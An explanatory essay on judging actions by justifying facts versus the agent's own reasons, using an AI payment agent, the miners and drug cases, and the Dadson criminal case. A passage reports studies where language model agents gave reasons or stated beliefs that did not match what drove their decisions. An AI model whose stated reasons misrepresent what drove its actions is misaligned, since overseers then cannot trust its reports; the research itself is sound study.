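# Judging an AI agent's action by the facts that justify it or by the agent's own reasons

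## What is the difference between a good reason for an action and the agent's reason for it?

A good reason for an action is a fact that counts in favour of doing it. An agent's reason is the consideration that led the agent to do it. The two are usually the same. When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic because the patient has an infection, the infection also justifies the prescription. But people sometimes do the right thing for a bad or irrelevant reason, or do the wrong thing on excellent evidence. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have long argued over how to judge such actions. The same problem now arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as moving money without a person approving each step. Most of them are language models with access to other software.

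Suppose a company has put such an agent in charge of paying its suppliers. The agent can release a payment or freeze it until a staff member has looked into it. An invoice for £8,000 arrives from a regular supplier, and the agent freezes the payment. Intruders have in fact taken over the supplier's account, and the money would have gone to them. The freeze could have come about in very different ways. Here are four, along with a variant (the false alarm) in which there was no hijack.

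1. *The detected hijack.* The supplier's bank reports that intruders have taken over the account. The agent checks the report against the payment details and freezes the payment because of the hijack.
2. *The misread rule.* The agent has no information about the hijack. Company rules demand a second signature on invoices above £50,000. The agent misreads the figure as £5,000 and freezes the payment for want of a signature.
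3. *The idle warning.* The bank's report is among the records that the agent has read, but the agent freezes the payment because it mistakes the invoice for a duplicate of one already paid.
4. *The false alarm.* The bank's report is detailed and credible, and the agent freezes the payment because of it. The bank has made a mistake, and the account is safe.
5. *The unfamiliar address.* The invoice came from an e-mail address that the supplier had never used before. The agent freezes any payment with an unfamiliar address attached, and it has no other information about the hijack.

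### Three kinds of reason

The hijack is a justifying ground for the freeze, which means it is a fact that counts in favour of the action whether or not the agent knows it. Philosophers call this a normative reason. A justifying ground may not be decisive, because other facts can count against the action. If the supplier has to pay its staff on Friday, that is a reason not to hold up the money. Here the hijack clearly outweighs it, since a day's delay would do little harm compared with a theft.

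A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. The same consideration can be both a good reason for an action and the agent's motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason to introduce it, and may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister could introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case the reduction in obesity would still be a good reason for the tax but not the reason she acted on.

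An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why an action happened, whether or not it favours the action or moved the agent as a reason. Shakespeare's Othello shows how this differs from a motivating reason. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. He has no good reason to kill her, since she is innocent and infidelity could not favour murder anyway. His motivating reason, which he would cite if asked, is her infidelity. Because she was faithful, the fact that explains the killing is instead that he believes her unfaithful, even though he deliberates about what she did and hardly at all about his own state of mind.

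Philosophers disagree about how to describe such errors. Donald Davidson, whose 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" shaped the modern debate, took an agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Few philosophers now hold that view, partly because Jonathan Dancy objected that it must be possible to act for a good reason, that good reasons are facts, and that a mental state is not a fact. Among those who accept this objection, some say that a false proposition can be a person's reason, and others say that Othello had only an apparent reason. The choice of description makes little difference to how we judge a payment agent.

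The distinction between motivating and explaining matters there. In the false alarm, the agent's motivating reason is a hijack that never happened, while the explanation of the freeze is that the agent had a credible report and believed an intruder controlled the account. A log entry that the agent "believed the account was compromised" records an explanatory reason, and would be just as true in the detected hijack. In the misread rule, the motivating reason is the missing signature, while the explanation includes the misreading and perhaps a flaw in the agent's training that the agent could not name.

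### Having the information and acting on it

The idle warning depends on the difference between representing a fact and acting on it. A representation is an internal state that carries information about a fact and that the agent can use in choosing what to do. A bank report in a database that the agent never opened does not qualify, and not every trace that a report leaves inside the agent does either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and identifies four things they look for: the state carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, the system can exploit its format, and the system actually uses it. A state can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person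 is looking at, but later stages of vision must rework them before a simple readout could extract it. A state can also hold relevant information in a readable format without affecting behaviour.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes a more demanding test. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, and the state has a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the map's owner does depends on that information. Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. Even a state that meets them can play no part in a particular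 act, since the conditions concern a kind of behaviour and not each single act. For example, an agent might act on hijack warnings all week, but freeze today's payment because it mistakes the payment for a duplicate.

Acting on a ground is doing something because of that ground. Philosophers have long puzzled over what this "because" means. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes Davidson's observation that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being why they did it. Davidson concluded that the reason must cause the action, though he did not claim that causing it is enough. An example from his later paper "Freedom to Act" shows why it is not. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens.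 His belief and desire caused the movement, but he never chose to let go. Similarly, if the bank's report exceeded a payment agent's input limit, and the agent froze every payment whenever that happened, the report would have caused the freeze without the agent acting on the hijack. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how a reason must cause an action for it to do so "in the right way", but none is generally accepted.

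A fact can also fail to be an agent's reason when the agent believes it only by luck. Suppose someone sees a stopped clock that shows five and leaves for an appointment, and it happens to be five. Several philosophers, including John Hyman, hold that an agent must know a fact to be guided by it, so the actual time did not guide this person. Dustin Locke disagrees. He imagines a driver in a district full of barn façades who happens to be looking at a real barn. Most philosophers would say that the driver does not know it is a barn, but Locke thinks the fact that it is one can still guide his steering. If Hyman is right, a true belief is not enough for the hijack to guide the agent in the detected hijack case. If a bank sent out takeover reports at random and one happened to be true, the agent's belief would be true only by luck, and on Hyman's view the hijack would not have guided its freeze.

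An unfamiliar address is a proxy. It usually accompanies the fact that would justify freezing the payment, but it is not that fact. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags*, a trade-press article on invoice fraud, lists new sender addresses and unusual amounts among the things that detection software flags. It warns that both can be innocent, since the address may belong to a legitimate contact and the large sum to a one-off project. The agent in this version relied on a sign, but so did the agent in the detected hijack, which relied on the bank's report. Nobody can detect a hijack without some sign. The two agents differ in how they handle it. An agent that took the new address as evidence of a hijack would release the payment once the supplier had confirmed the address through a trusted contact, while an agent that reacts to the address as such would keep the payment frozen even then.

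| Version | Does the ground obtain? | Does the agent represent it? | Did the agent act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected hijack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misread rule | Yes | No | No |
| Idle warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| False alarm | No | It represents a hijack that did not happen | No, only on an apparent ground |
| Unfamiliar address | Yes | No, only a proxy for it | No, it acted on the proxy |

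Mismatches of this sort turn up in experiments. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of language model agents that decide on someone else's behalf, sorted a sample of replies by whether the action was correct and whether the reasoning could be traced to evidence the agent had permission to use. Both were true of 70% of replies. In 8%, the action was correct but the reasoning was only weakly grounded in that evidence; these were about one in ten of the correct actions. In 19%, the action was wrong although the reasoning was faithful to the evidence, and the remaining 3% failed on both counts. The agents had to cite evidence in a fixed format, so the figures describe the reasons they gave, which may differ from what produced their choices.

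### Four questions about one freeze

A manager or a court reviewing the freeze may want to know whether it was the right act, and the agent's motives seem to have little to do with that. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn't's*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but not for the reasons that make it required. In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished the act, which is the thing done and is right or wrong, from the action, which is the doing of it from a certain motive and is good or bad. Scanlon, in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, discusses a related case from Judith Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the prospect of his death. Her motive is a serious moral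 fault, but the patient should not have to wait for a kinder doctor.

These examples do not settle the case of the misread rule, because the tyrant and the doctor know the relevant facts but care about the wrong ones, while the agent that misread the rule lacked the relevant fact. Objectivists think that what an agent ought to do depends on all the facts, so they would still call the freeze right. Perspectivists would not, because they consider only the facts or evidence within the agent's reach.

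Whether the agent was entitled to freeze the payment depends on the information it had. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* describes someone who takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that the candy contains poison. The prank saves the child's life. Derek Parfit would say that the act is wrong relative to the prankster's beliefs but not relative to the facts, and he adds a sense of "wrong" relative to the available evidence. Relative to the evidence, the agent in the false alarm case was entitled to freeze the payment, although there was nothing to protect it from. The agent that misread the rule was not entitled to do so, because the text of the rule gave no support for its belief about the signature, even though the freeze fits both that belief and the facts. Its freeze is a case of unknowing justification, in which a fact the agent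 is unaware of counts in its favour. This is much like the case of the English constable Dadson, who stood trial in 1850 for shooting a fleeing thief without knowing what might have made the shot lawful.

Credit and blame depend more on the agent's reasons. On Scanlon's account, moral criticism assesses how people govern themselves, including what they consider and what they count for or against acting. Credit of this kind is called moral worth, and earning it can require more than being aware of the right fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Julia Markovits's example of a person who runs into a burning house because a child is inside, but who wants to save the child only for the reward. The child's danger motivates the rescuer in a sense, but the rescue earns little praise.

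The company may care most about whether the agent will act well next time. On that question, the agent that acted on a false alarm is more reassuring than the one that misread the signature rule, even though only the second stopped a theft. An agent that heeds credible reports will usually be right, while one that misreads the rule will hold up genuine invoices above £5,000 and may let a hijacked one through below that amount. The agent that reacts to unfamiliar addresses could miss a fraudulent invoice sent from a supplier's own compromised mailbox, which ITWeb notes may escape scrutiny if everything else looks normal. Acting well once for the right reason doesn't guarantee that an agent will do so again, either. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Determined by Reasons*, Susanne Mantel's book on acting for normative reasons, raises the question of whether someone could act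 for such a reason just once, with no disposition to do so again. Mantel answers that the disposition may be present but suppressed, in which case the company still could not rely on the agent to catch the next hijacked invoice.

### Why the table is hard to fill in for an AI agent

The bank can establish whether a hijack took place, but the other two columns are much harder to fill in for an AI agent. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, but finding information there does not show that the model used it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model navigating a simple text maze. In three cases the model correctly reported, when asked, that a wall blocked a certain direction, but moved in that direction anyway. This evidence is limited because it comes from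 one small model, the three cases are illustrations, and the questions were asked separately from the decision itself. Okcu and colleagues also caution that their failed attempts to steer the model by editing its internal activity do not prove that the model didn't use the information there.

Asking the agent for its reasons does not solve the problem. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined language model agents making poker decisions.

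In a third of the errors that *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* analyses, the agent stated plausible inputs and the correct rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them. So even if the records of a frozen payment contain the bank's report, an explanation that cites it and the right action, the agent could have frozen the payment because of either the idle warning or the detected hijack.

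## Can a fact the agent does not know make its action right?

Even if the company could read its agent's reasons perfectly, it would still have to decide whether a hijack the agent knew nothing about made the freeze right. Objectivists think it did, because they judge an action by all the facts. Perspectivists disagree, because they judge it by the information available to the agent. In the false-alarm case, perspectivists approve of the freeze, while objectivists call it an excusable mistake.

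### The glass of petrol

The best-known example in this debate comes from Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams thought it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he drinks it, his belief explains what he did, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. We would explain his drinking in the same way if the belief were true, but Williams decided that this does not give the man a reason to drink. He thought that a theory of reasons should cover what people can correctly conclude by deliberating as well as what explains their behaviour.

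Williams also held that people can have reasons they don't know about. A fact gives someone such a reason if knowing it would move them to act, given what they already want. He added that the fact must bear fairly closely on what the person is doing. Otherwise we would say only that they would have a reason if they knew the fact. An agent whose task includes stopping fraud seems to meet this condition when it doesn't know that intruders control the account it is about to pay.

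Perspectivists reject the verdict on the petrol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people who act on reasonable but false beliefs often act rationally, and that acting rationally means acting for reasons one has. They similarly argue that a host who has no idea that a cake is poisoned seems justified in offering it to guests. Objectivists can answer that acting rationally requires only acting consistently with one's rational beliefs. They can also deny that the host's action was justified.

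In *Having False Reasons*, Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath take a position between these two, distinguishing the reasons there are from the reasons a person has. If a building has just caught fire, there is a reason for everyone to leave, but someone who has noticed nothing does not have that reason and may be rational to stay. More controversially, they think a person can have a reason that isn't a fact. Their example is Bernie, who reaches for what he takes to be a gin and tonic when the bartender has forgotten the gin. Bernie is as rational as he would have been had the gin been there, and he acts on the same consideration, that the glass contains gin and tonic. If rational action requires acting on reasons one has, that false consideration must be a reason he has. People seldom base their choices on facts about their own beliefs, which counts against saying instead that his reason is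 the fact that he believes there is gin in the glass. By this reasoning, the payment agent in the false alarm had a reason to freeze the payment even though there was no reason to freeze it.

None of this settles what the agent ought to do, all things considered. Kiesewetter (2011) points out in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* that someone could accept that unknown facts are reasons and still hold that an agent's ignorance stops those facts from counting towards what it ought to do. A perspectivist can therefore agree that the hijack is a justifying ground for the freeze in the misread rule case, but deny that the agent ought to have frozen the payment.

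### Choosing an option you know is not the best

The man with the petrol does what he thinks is best and is unlucky. Objectivism has more trouble with cases where the agent knows that the sensible choice is not the best one. Donald Regan devised such a case in 1980, and *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made a version of it famous. Ten miners are trapped together, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live, and if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the miner lowest down drowns.

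| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The expected number of miners saved is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For blocking A it is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. Almost everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But wherever the miners are, blocking the right shaft would save one more than blocking neither, so the rescuers know that blocking neither is not the best choice in light of all the facts.

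Frank Jackson's drug case, published in 1991, has the same structure. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, uses values that Michael Zimmerman assigned to the outcomes: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for no treatment and −100 for death. Drug A is worth 40. The expected value of B, and likewise of C, is (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × −100) = −25, which is worse than leaving John untreated. The exact figure for death hardly matters, because drug A has the highest expected value as long as death is valued below 30.

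A payment agent could face the same choice. Suppose it knows that intruders have redirected one of two £8,000 payments, but not which one, and that delaying a genuine payment costs the company £200. Freezing both costs £200 for certain. Freezing one at random costs nothing if the agent picks the redirected payment and £8,200 if it picks the genuine one, an average of £4,100. The agent should freeze both, although it knows that one of the freezes is a mistake.

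G. E. Moore, an early objectivist, said that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if our evidence makes it probable that it is the best option. That doesn't justify blocking neither shaft, because this has no chance of being the best option, while blocking either one has a one-half chance. Kolodny and MacFarlane add that nobody should speed through a blind country crossroads just because there is very probably no car coming, though speeding might be fine at the same odds if the only hazard were a muddy puddle. They credit Allan Gibbard with the explanation that knowing what we ought to do in light of all the facts gives us only a ranking of the outcomes, whereas a decision under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse they are. In the miners case, if blocking neither shaft saved four miners instead of nine, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but blocking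 one shaft would save more people on average.

Kiesewetter argues that objectivism would guide Jill badly, which is worse than giving her no guidance. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If Jill is an objectivist, she believes that she ought to give whichever of drugs B and C is the cure, and she can do that only if she doesn't give drug A. She must therefore intend not to give drug A, which leads her to take a 50% risk of killing John for a 50% chance of curing a harmless complaint.

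### How objectivists reply

Objectivists have traditionally replied by separating wrongness from blame. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, imagines that Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence suggests that the switch is harmless, but someone has wired it to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham thinks that flipping the switch would be wrong, but that nobody could blame Chen for it. He compares it to taking someone else's jacket by mistake because it looks identical to your own. Given what Chen believes, she would even deserve blame for refusing to help, although she ought to refuse.

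Graham argues that an objective theory can guide Jill to drug A if she combines it with a theory of rational choice. Suppose a selfish person believes that only pleasure and pain affect how well their life goes. They could estimate how pleasant each possible outcome would be, weight the estimates by probability and choose accordingly. They would be using their theory of well-being to decide, even though it doesn't mention evidence. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person could not use an objective moral theory in the same way. Graham also answers the possible objection that a moral theory should give guidance on its own by pointing out that no theory does, since people also need logic to apply one.

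In earlier work that Smith discusses, Graham adds that some wrongs are worse than others. Killing John would be far worse than failing to cure him completely, so a conscientious doctor will knowingly commit the lesser wrong rather than risk the greater. Graham can therefore reply to Kiesewetter that a conscientious person will sometimes do what she knows to be wrong. He thinks that when we say Jill "ought" to give drug A, we mean that doing so is the best means to her goals. A devil could use the word in the same sense when choosing between a plague and an earthquake.

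Smith thinks this misdescribes what we say about Jill. Even if Jill cared nothing for morality, we would still say that she morally ought to give the safe drug. Graham later tied this "ought" to the goals Jill ideally ought to have, but Smith replies that those goals must be moral ones, which makes it a moral "ought" after all. In her own two-tier theory, the upper tier contains principles about what is objectively right, and the lower tier contains guides for people who cannot tell what those principles require, such as "do what will maximise expected value".

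An engineer who agreed with Graham and one who agreed with Kiesewetter could build the same payment agent, which would freeze both payments in the example above. Graham would say that the agent had blamelessly frozen one payment that it ought to have released, while Kiesewetter would say that it had done what it ought to do. The guidance argument is therefore weaker against an objectivist who also has a theory of rational choice than against Moore.

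Perspectivists also have a guidance problem. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, argues that obligation depends on expected value, rather than on actual value or on what the agent thinks would have the most value. He concedes that this view may offer no very helpful answer to someone who doesn't know what they ought to do and asks. Smith notes that few people are in a position to work out expected values.

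### Advice from someone who knows more

Perspectivists also have to explain how anyone can give good advice. In a dialogue that Kolodny and MacFarlane invent, a rescuer concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open. An adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." The adviser seems to be answering the rescuer's own question and correcting her mistake. But if what she ought to do depends on her evidence, she already had the correct answer and the adviser's reply is false. Judith Thomson, a long-standing objectivist, said that when people ask her for moral advice, she tries to find out what is the case, not only what they believe.

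Kolodny and MacFarlane object to the obvious answer that the adviser's statement becomes true because it gives the rescuer new evidence. They argue that this doesn't explain the "No", because the two speakers would then be making compatible claims about different bodies of evidence. The answer also fails if the rescuer has good reason to distrust the adviser, since she then learns nothing from being told.

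Kiesewetter improves on this answer by arguing that what Jill ought to do at noon depends on the evidence she will have at noon, not on what she has when she or anyone else discusses it. So if an adviser who knows that drug C is the cure tells her at eleven that she ought to give C, the statement is literally true, because she will have that information by noon. Her earlier belief that she ought to give A was false, and she can sensibly take it back. We could not explain this if what she ought to do depended only on the evidence she has at the time of the conversation.

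Kiesewetter says that if the adviser is out of earshot, Jill ought to give drug A, and the adviser should accept this while regretting it. If Jill hears the adviser but distrusts him, what she ought to do depends on whether her distrust is reasonable. Unreasonable distrust amounts to ignoring available evidence, so in that case she ought to give C. If she has good grounds for suspicion, following his advice would be too risky and she ought to give A. An informed bystander who withholds what he knows could truthfully tell her that she ought to give A, but this would mislead her, because people usually take such remarks to rest on the best information that anyone present can supply.

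These verdicts seem right as instructions to Jill, but they leave out the adviser's hope that she will happen to pick C. Objectivists can say that the adviser hopes she will do what she ought to do. Kiesewetter has to say that the adviser hopes she will do something she ought not to do but that would turn out well. Kiesewetter accepts this and compares action with belief. People who care about the truth want to believe whatever is true, but they still ought not to believe that a fair coin has landed heads before they have seen it.

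Kolodny and MacFarlane draw the more radical conclusion that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q", is not generally valid. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. But they ought to block neither, and Kolodny and MacFarlane give up the rule to avoid this contradiction. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, takes from their work the requirements that any theory of words like "ought" must make their meaning depend on a body of information, and that *modus ponens* must fail when they are involved. Kiesewetter objects to theories that tie "ought" to the information of whoever is speaking or judging, because they allow incompatible claims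 about what one person ought to do at one time to be true together.

### Does it help to distinguish several senses of "ought"?

Perhaps each camp is right about its own sense of the word. Derek Parfit took this approach in *On What Matters*. The Philosophers' Magazine sets out his three senses of "wrong", in each of which an act is wrong if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, under a certain condition. For the fact-relative sense, the condition is that we know all the morally relevant facts. For the belief-relative sense, it is that our beliefs about those facts are true. For the evidence-relative sense, it is that we believe what the evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs are true. Parfit distinguishes the same three senses of "ought". In one of his examples, you believe that you must run from a poisonous snake to survive, but only standing still will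 save you. You ought to run in the belief-relative sense and to stand still in the fact-relative sense.

These distinctions are useful for reviewing an action afterwards. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), an essay on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, uses the objective "ought" for the best choice, the one an ideal observer would hope for, and the subjective "ought" for the wisest choice on the evidence. According to the essay, someone who departs from the wisest choice has shown a failing as an agent.

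The different senses of "ought" are less useful to an agent that has yet to decide. It can consistently accept that it ought to freeze a payment relative to one body of information and release it relative to another, but it cannot do both. Graham argues that a conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, and that the two camps disagree about the answer. Perspectivists such as Zimmerman, Kiesewetter and Errol Lord make the same point. Parfit himself took the perspectivist side for people making a decision. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, quotes a passage in which Parfit says that people can disregard the fact-relative sense while they are making up their minds.

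The miners case also raises a technical problem for defining the belief-relative "ought" as what people ought to do, given all the facts, if their beliefs were true. The rescuers believe that the miners are in one of two shafts and that each is equally likely. Those beliefs are true, so the definition implies that the rescuers ought to block the shaft where the miners are. But Parfit wants the belief-relative answer to be the option that is certain to save most of the miners. Kiesewetter considers this the best counterexample to defining one sense of "ought" in terms of the other.

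Three senses would not be enough either. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. He sees that if the rescuers block neither shaft, a clay wall will collapse and either everyone will live or everyone will drown. If they block A, nine are certain to survive, so he tells them to block A. His "ought" is based on neither the full facts nor the rescuers' evidence. We could instead use a single sense and add what we are taking as given, as in "what ought she to do, given only what she knows?" The Philosophers' Magazine considers this and finds it hard to make sense of. A promise may bind someone only if she made it freely, so we cannot say what she ought to do "given only" that she promised. Parfit's senses help a company describe what went wrong, but they don't settle the dispute about what the agent should do next.

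### Evidence the agent has and evidence it could get

Kiesewetter rejects the belief-relative version of perspectivism, partly because it would let people escape an obligation by refusing to believe a truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. He treats a fact as available evidence if the person would take it into account when using their rational capacities properly. In the misread-rule example, the correct threshold of £50,000 is available evidence because the agent had the text in front of it.

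Evidence the agent could have obtained is harder to deal with. Suppose that on the evening before her decision Jill has good reason to search the medical journals, and that a night of reading would show her that C is the cure. Going to bed early instead would not make it true that she ought to give A. But it would be too demanding to count everything she could find out. Suppose, in another case, that the journals contain nothing useful, but that a former colleague discovered the cure a few days ago without her knowing. She has no reason to call him, so she would not learn what he knows even if she did everything her evidence supported.

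Kiesewetter's solution is to count the evidence Jill would have if she looked for evidence as she ought to from now on. Whether she ought to look now depends only on the evidence she has now, so the definition is not circular. Her obligations can change as time runs out. In the evening, it may be true that she ought to give C the next afternoon. If she neglects her reading and wakes up too late to catch up, she ought to give A instead.

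The same applies to a payment due at five o'clock. Suppose that at nine the agent has good reason to confirm the account details with the supplier, who would reveal the hijack. Then it is already true at nine that the agent ought not to release the payment at five, even though it has no evidence of the hijack yet. If a bank clerk knows about the hijack but the agent has no reason to contact the bank, the clerk's knowledge does not affect what the agent ought to do.

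### Judging the two freezes

If we again assume that delaying a genuine payment costs £200, then in both the misread rule and the false alarm, releasing the payment has an expected cost of £8,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of a hijack, and freezing it has an expected cost of £200 × (1 − *p*). Freezing is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 2.4%. A detailed and credible report from a bank puts *p* well above that. For an ordinary invoice with no warning signs, *p* might be one in ten thousand, so releasing the payment has an expected cost of £0.80 and freezing it costs almost £200.

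| What counts | What the agent ought to do in the misread rule | What the agent ought to do in the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | Freeze | Release |
| The agent's beliefs | Freeze | Freeze |
| The evidence available to the agent | Release | Freeze |

In the misread-rule case, the agent's beliefs support a freeze because the agent thought a signature was missing. The entry for the available evidence assumes that the agent was not required to make any check that would have exposed the hijack. The legal philosopher John Gardner would call neither freeze justified, because he holds that an act is justified only if the facts favour it and the agent acts for that reason. Whether either freeze has moral worth is a separate question.

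The evidence-relative verdicts are the most useful for setting the agent's instructions. A rule based on credible reports can be tested and improved, whereas no agent can follow the perfect rule, "Freeze payments to hijacked accounts and release the rest," without evidence. But the company also needs the objectivist's verdict, because someone has to tell the supplier that the money was never at risk and ask the bank why its report was wrong.

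The deployer may know more than the agent. Suppose that in the misread rule case, the company's fraud team already knew of the hijack but had not passed the warning on. If the agent had read the rule correctly and released the payment, a perspectivist would say that the agent did what it ought to do and the fraud team did not. An objectivist would call the release wrong but would not blame the agent, and would also criticize the fraud team.

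In the false alarm, suppose a manager discovers the bank's error and tells the agent to release the money. The agent ought to release it if the instruction comes through a channel it can verify, because it then has, in effect, the manager's evidence. But if the instruction comes in an ordinary e-mail of the kind that fraudsters send, the agent has good grounds for distrust and ought to keep the payment frozen, even though the manager is right.

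Another option is to pool everything that the company and its agent know, and ask what "we" ought to have done. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider a pooled standard of this kind and find no natural limit on whose knowledge counts. Even an adviser nobody expected to hear from can correct the rescuers, such as a physicist running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft who happens to have heard the miners. If all such sources count, the standard becomes almost as remote from the person deciding as the full facts. A company can set a limit in advance by listing the records its agent must check before paying and the staff who must pass warnings to it. If the agent then pays despite a warning in those records, the failure is the agent's, and if a member of staff withheld the warning, the failure is theirs.

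## Is someone who is justified without knowing it justified in law?

When someone does something that would normally be a crime, unaware of a fact that would have made it lawful, a criminal court must decide whether that fact helps their defence. This is a narrower question than what an agent ought to do. The leading English case is *R v Dadson*, decided in 1850.

### The constable and the wood thief

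George Dadson was a parish constable at Cranbrook in Kent, according to a timeline in the magazine Top Cover. J. C. Smith's *Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (1989) recounts that Dadson's job was to watch a copse from which thieves had been taking wood, and that he carried a loaded gun. A man came out with stolen wood, ignored Dadson's calls to stop and ran away. Dadson had no other way to stop him, so he shot him in the leg.

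The prosecution charged Dadson with unlawfully shooting at the man with intent to cause him grievous bodily harm. The court assumed that it was lawful at the time to wound a fleeing felon to arrest him. Under the Larceny Act 1827, stealing growing wood was a felony only if the thief had two previous convictions for it. The man had been convicted repeatedly, so he was a felon, but Dadson didn't know that. The judge told the jury that a felony Dadson didn't know about did not justify the shooting. The jury convicted Dadson, and the judges who later considered the case agreed with the conviction.

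Such cases hardly ever reach a court. Westen doubts that any criminal-law theorist could document another one (*Unwitting Justification*, 2018). Theorists keep returning to the problem because it bears on what a justification is. A justification makes lawful an act that would otherwise be a crime. The standard example, also used in the encyclopedia article *Justification*, is necessary and reasonable force against an attacker. An excuse only spares the person from punishment. J. C. Smith points out that nobody would call a nine-year-old justified in stabbing a playmate to death, but English law excuses the child because the child is under ten.

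Some excuses clearly depend on what the person knew. J. C. Smith imagines a man who is wondering whether to throw a brick through an enemy's window. Someone behind him threatens to shoot him unless he throws it, but the man is hard of hearing, doesn't hear the threat, and throws the brick out of spite. He cannot plead duress, because a threat he never heard put no pressure on him. It is less clear whether justifications depend on what the person knew, because the facts that make an act lawful seem to do so whatever the person was thinking.

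Glanville Williams, a leading English criminal lawyer, argued for many years that the court got Dadson's case wrong. If the court was right, he said, a British soldier who kills an enemy in battle while believing that he is killing his own drill sergeant is a murderer. J. C. Smith replies that murder means killing someone "under the Queen's peace", which an enemy soldier is not. Part of the crime is therefore missing, whatever the soldier thought. Part of the crime was also missing in *R v Deller* (1952), in which a man who thought he was lying about a car had accidentally told the truth and so had made no false statement. Dadson, by contrast, had done everything in the definition of his offence, unless the word "unlawfully" excluded his act, which was the point in dispute.

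J. C. Smith concludes that the matter is a policy choice that logic does not settle. He finds the court's choice reasonable, because it was pure chance that the thief had a record, and this did not make Dadson's conduct any better. Parliament has sometimes chosen differently, as in Acts of 1967 and 1984 that allowed anyone to arrest a person who was in fact committing a sufficiently serious offence, even without reasonable grounds for suspicion.

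### Deeds, knowledge and beliefs

The modern debate began with an exchange between two American scholars, Paul Robinson and George Fletcher. In *A Theory of Justification*, Robinson (1975) argued from the purposes of punishment. He held that convicting people who have done no harm undermines deterrence by weakening the stigma of conviction for those who have, and serves no retributive purpose because there is no harm to punish. He concluded that an act that turns out to be beneficial, or at least harmless, falls outside the proper scope of criminal law. On this view, the act's effects justify it, whatever the person knew.

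Fletcher replied in the same year with "The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason". He agreed that the justifying facts must exist, but held that the person must also know of them. This fits into a scheme, described in a New York Review of Books review of one of his later books, in which wrongdoing is an act that meets the definition of an offence and has no justification, and a conviction also requires the absence of an excuse. So if Fletcher is right, whether someone has done wrong at all can depend partly on what they knew.

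Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, called his own view a "deeds" theory and the opposing view a "reasons" theory. He argued that the deeds theory gives fairer results, fits people's intuitions better and makes it clearer to the public what the law allows.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, bases justification on belief rather than on the facts. People who believe they must use force to protect themselves can claim a justification even if nobody was attacking them. Westen notes that under the Code even an unreasonable belief is a defence to attempted murder, whereas New York's highest court required a reasonable one in *People v Goetz* (1986). Under the Code, someone with an unreasonable belief can still be convicted of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. Someone who does not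 believe that force is necessary cannot claim the justification, even if the force is in fact necessary.

| View | Someone unaware of the justifying facts | Someone reasonably mistaken about them |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | Justified, though possibly guilty of an attempt | Excused |
| Fletcher | Not justified | Excused |
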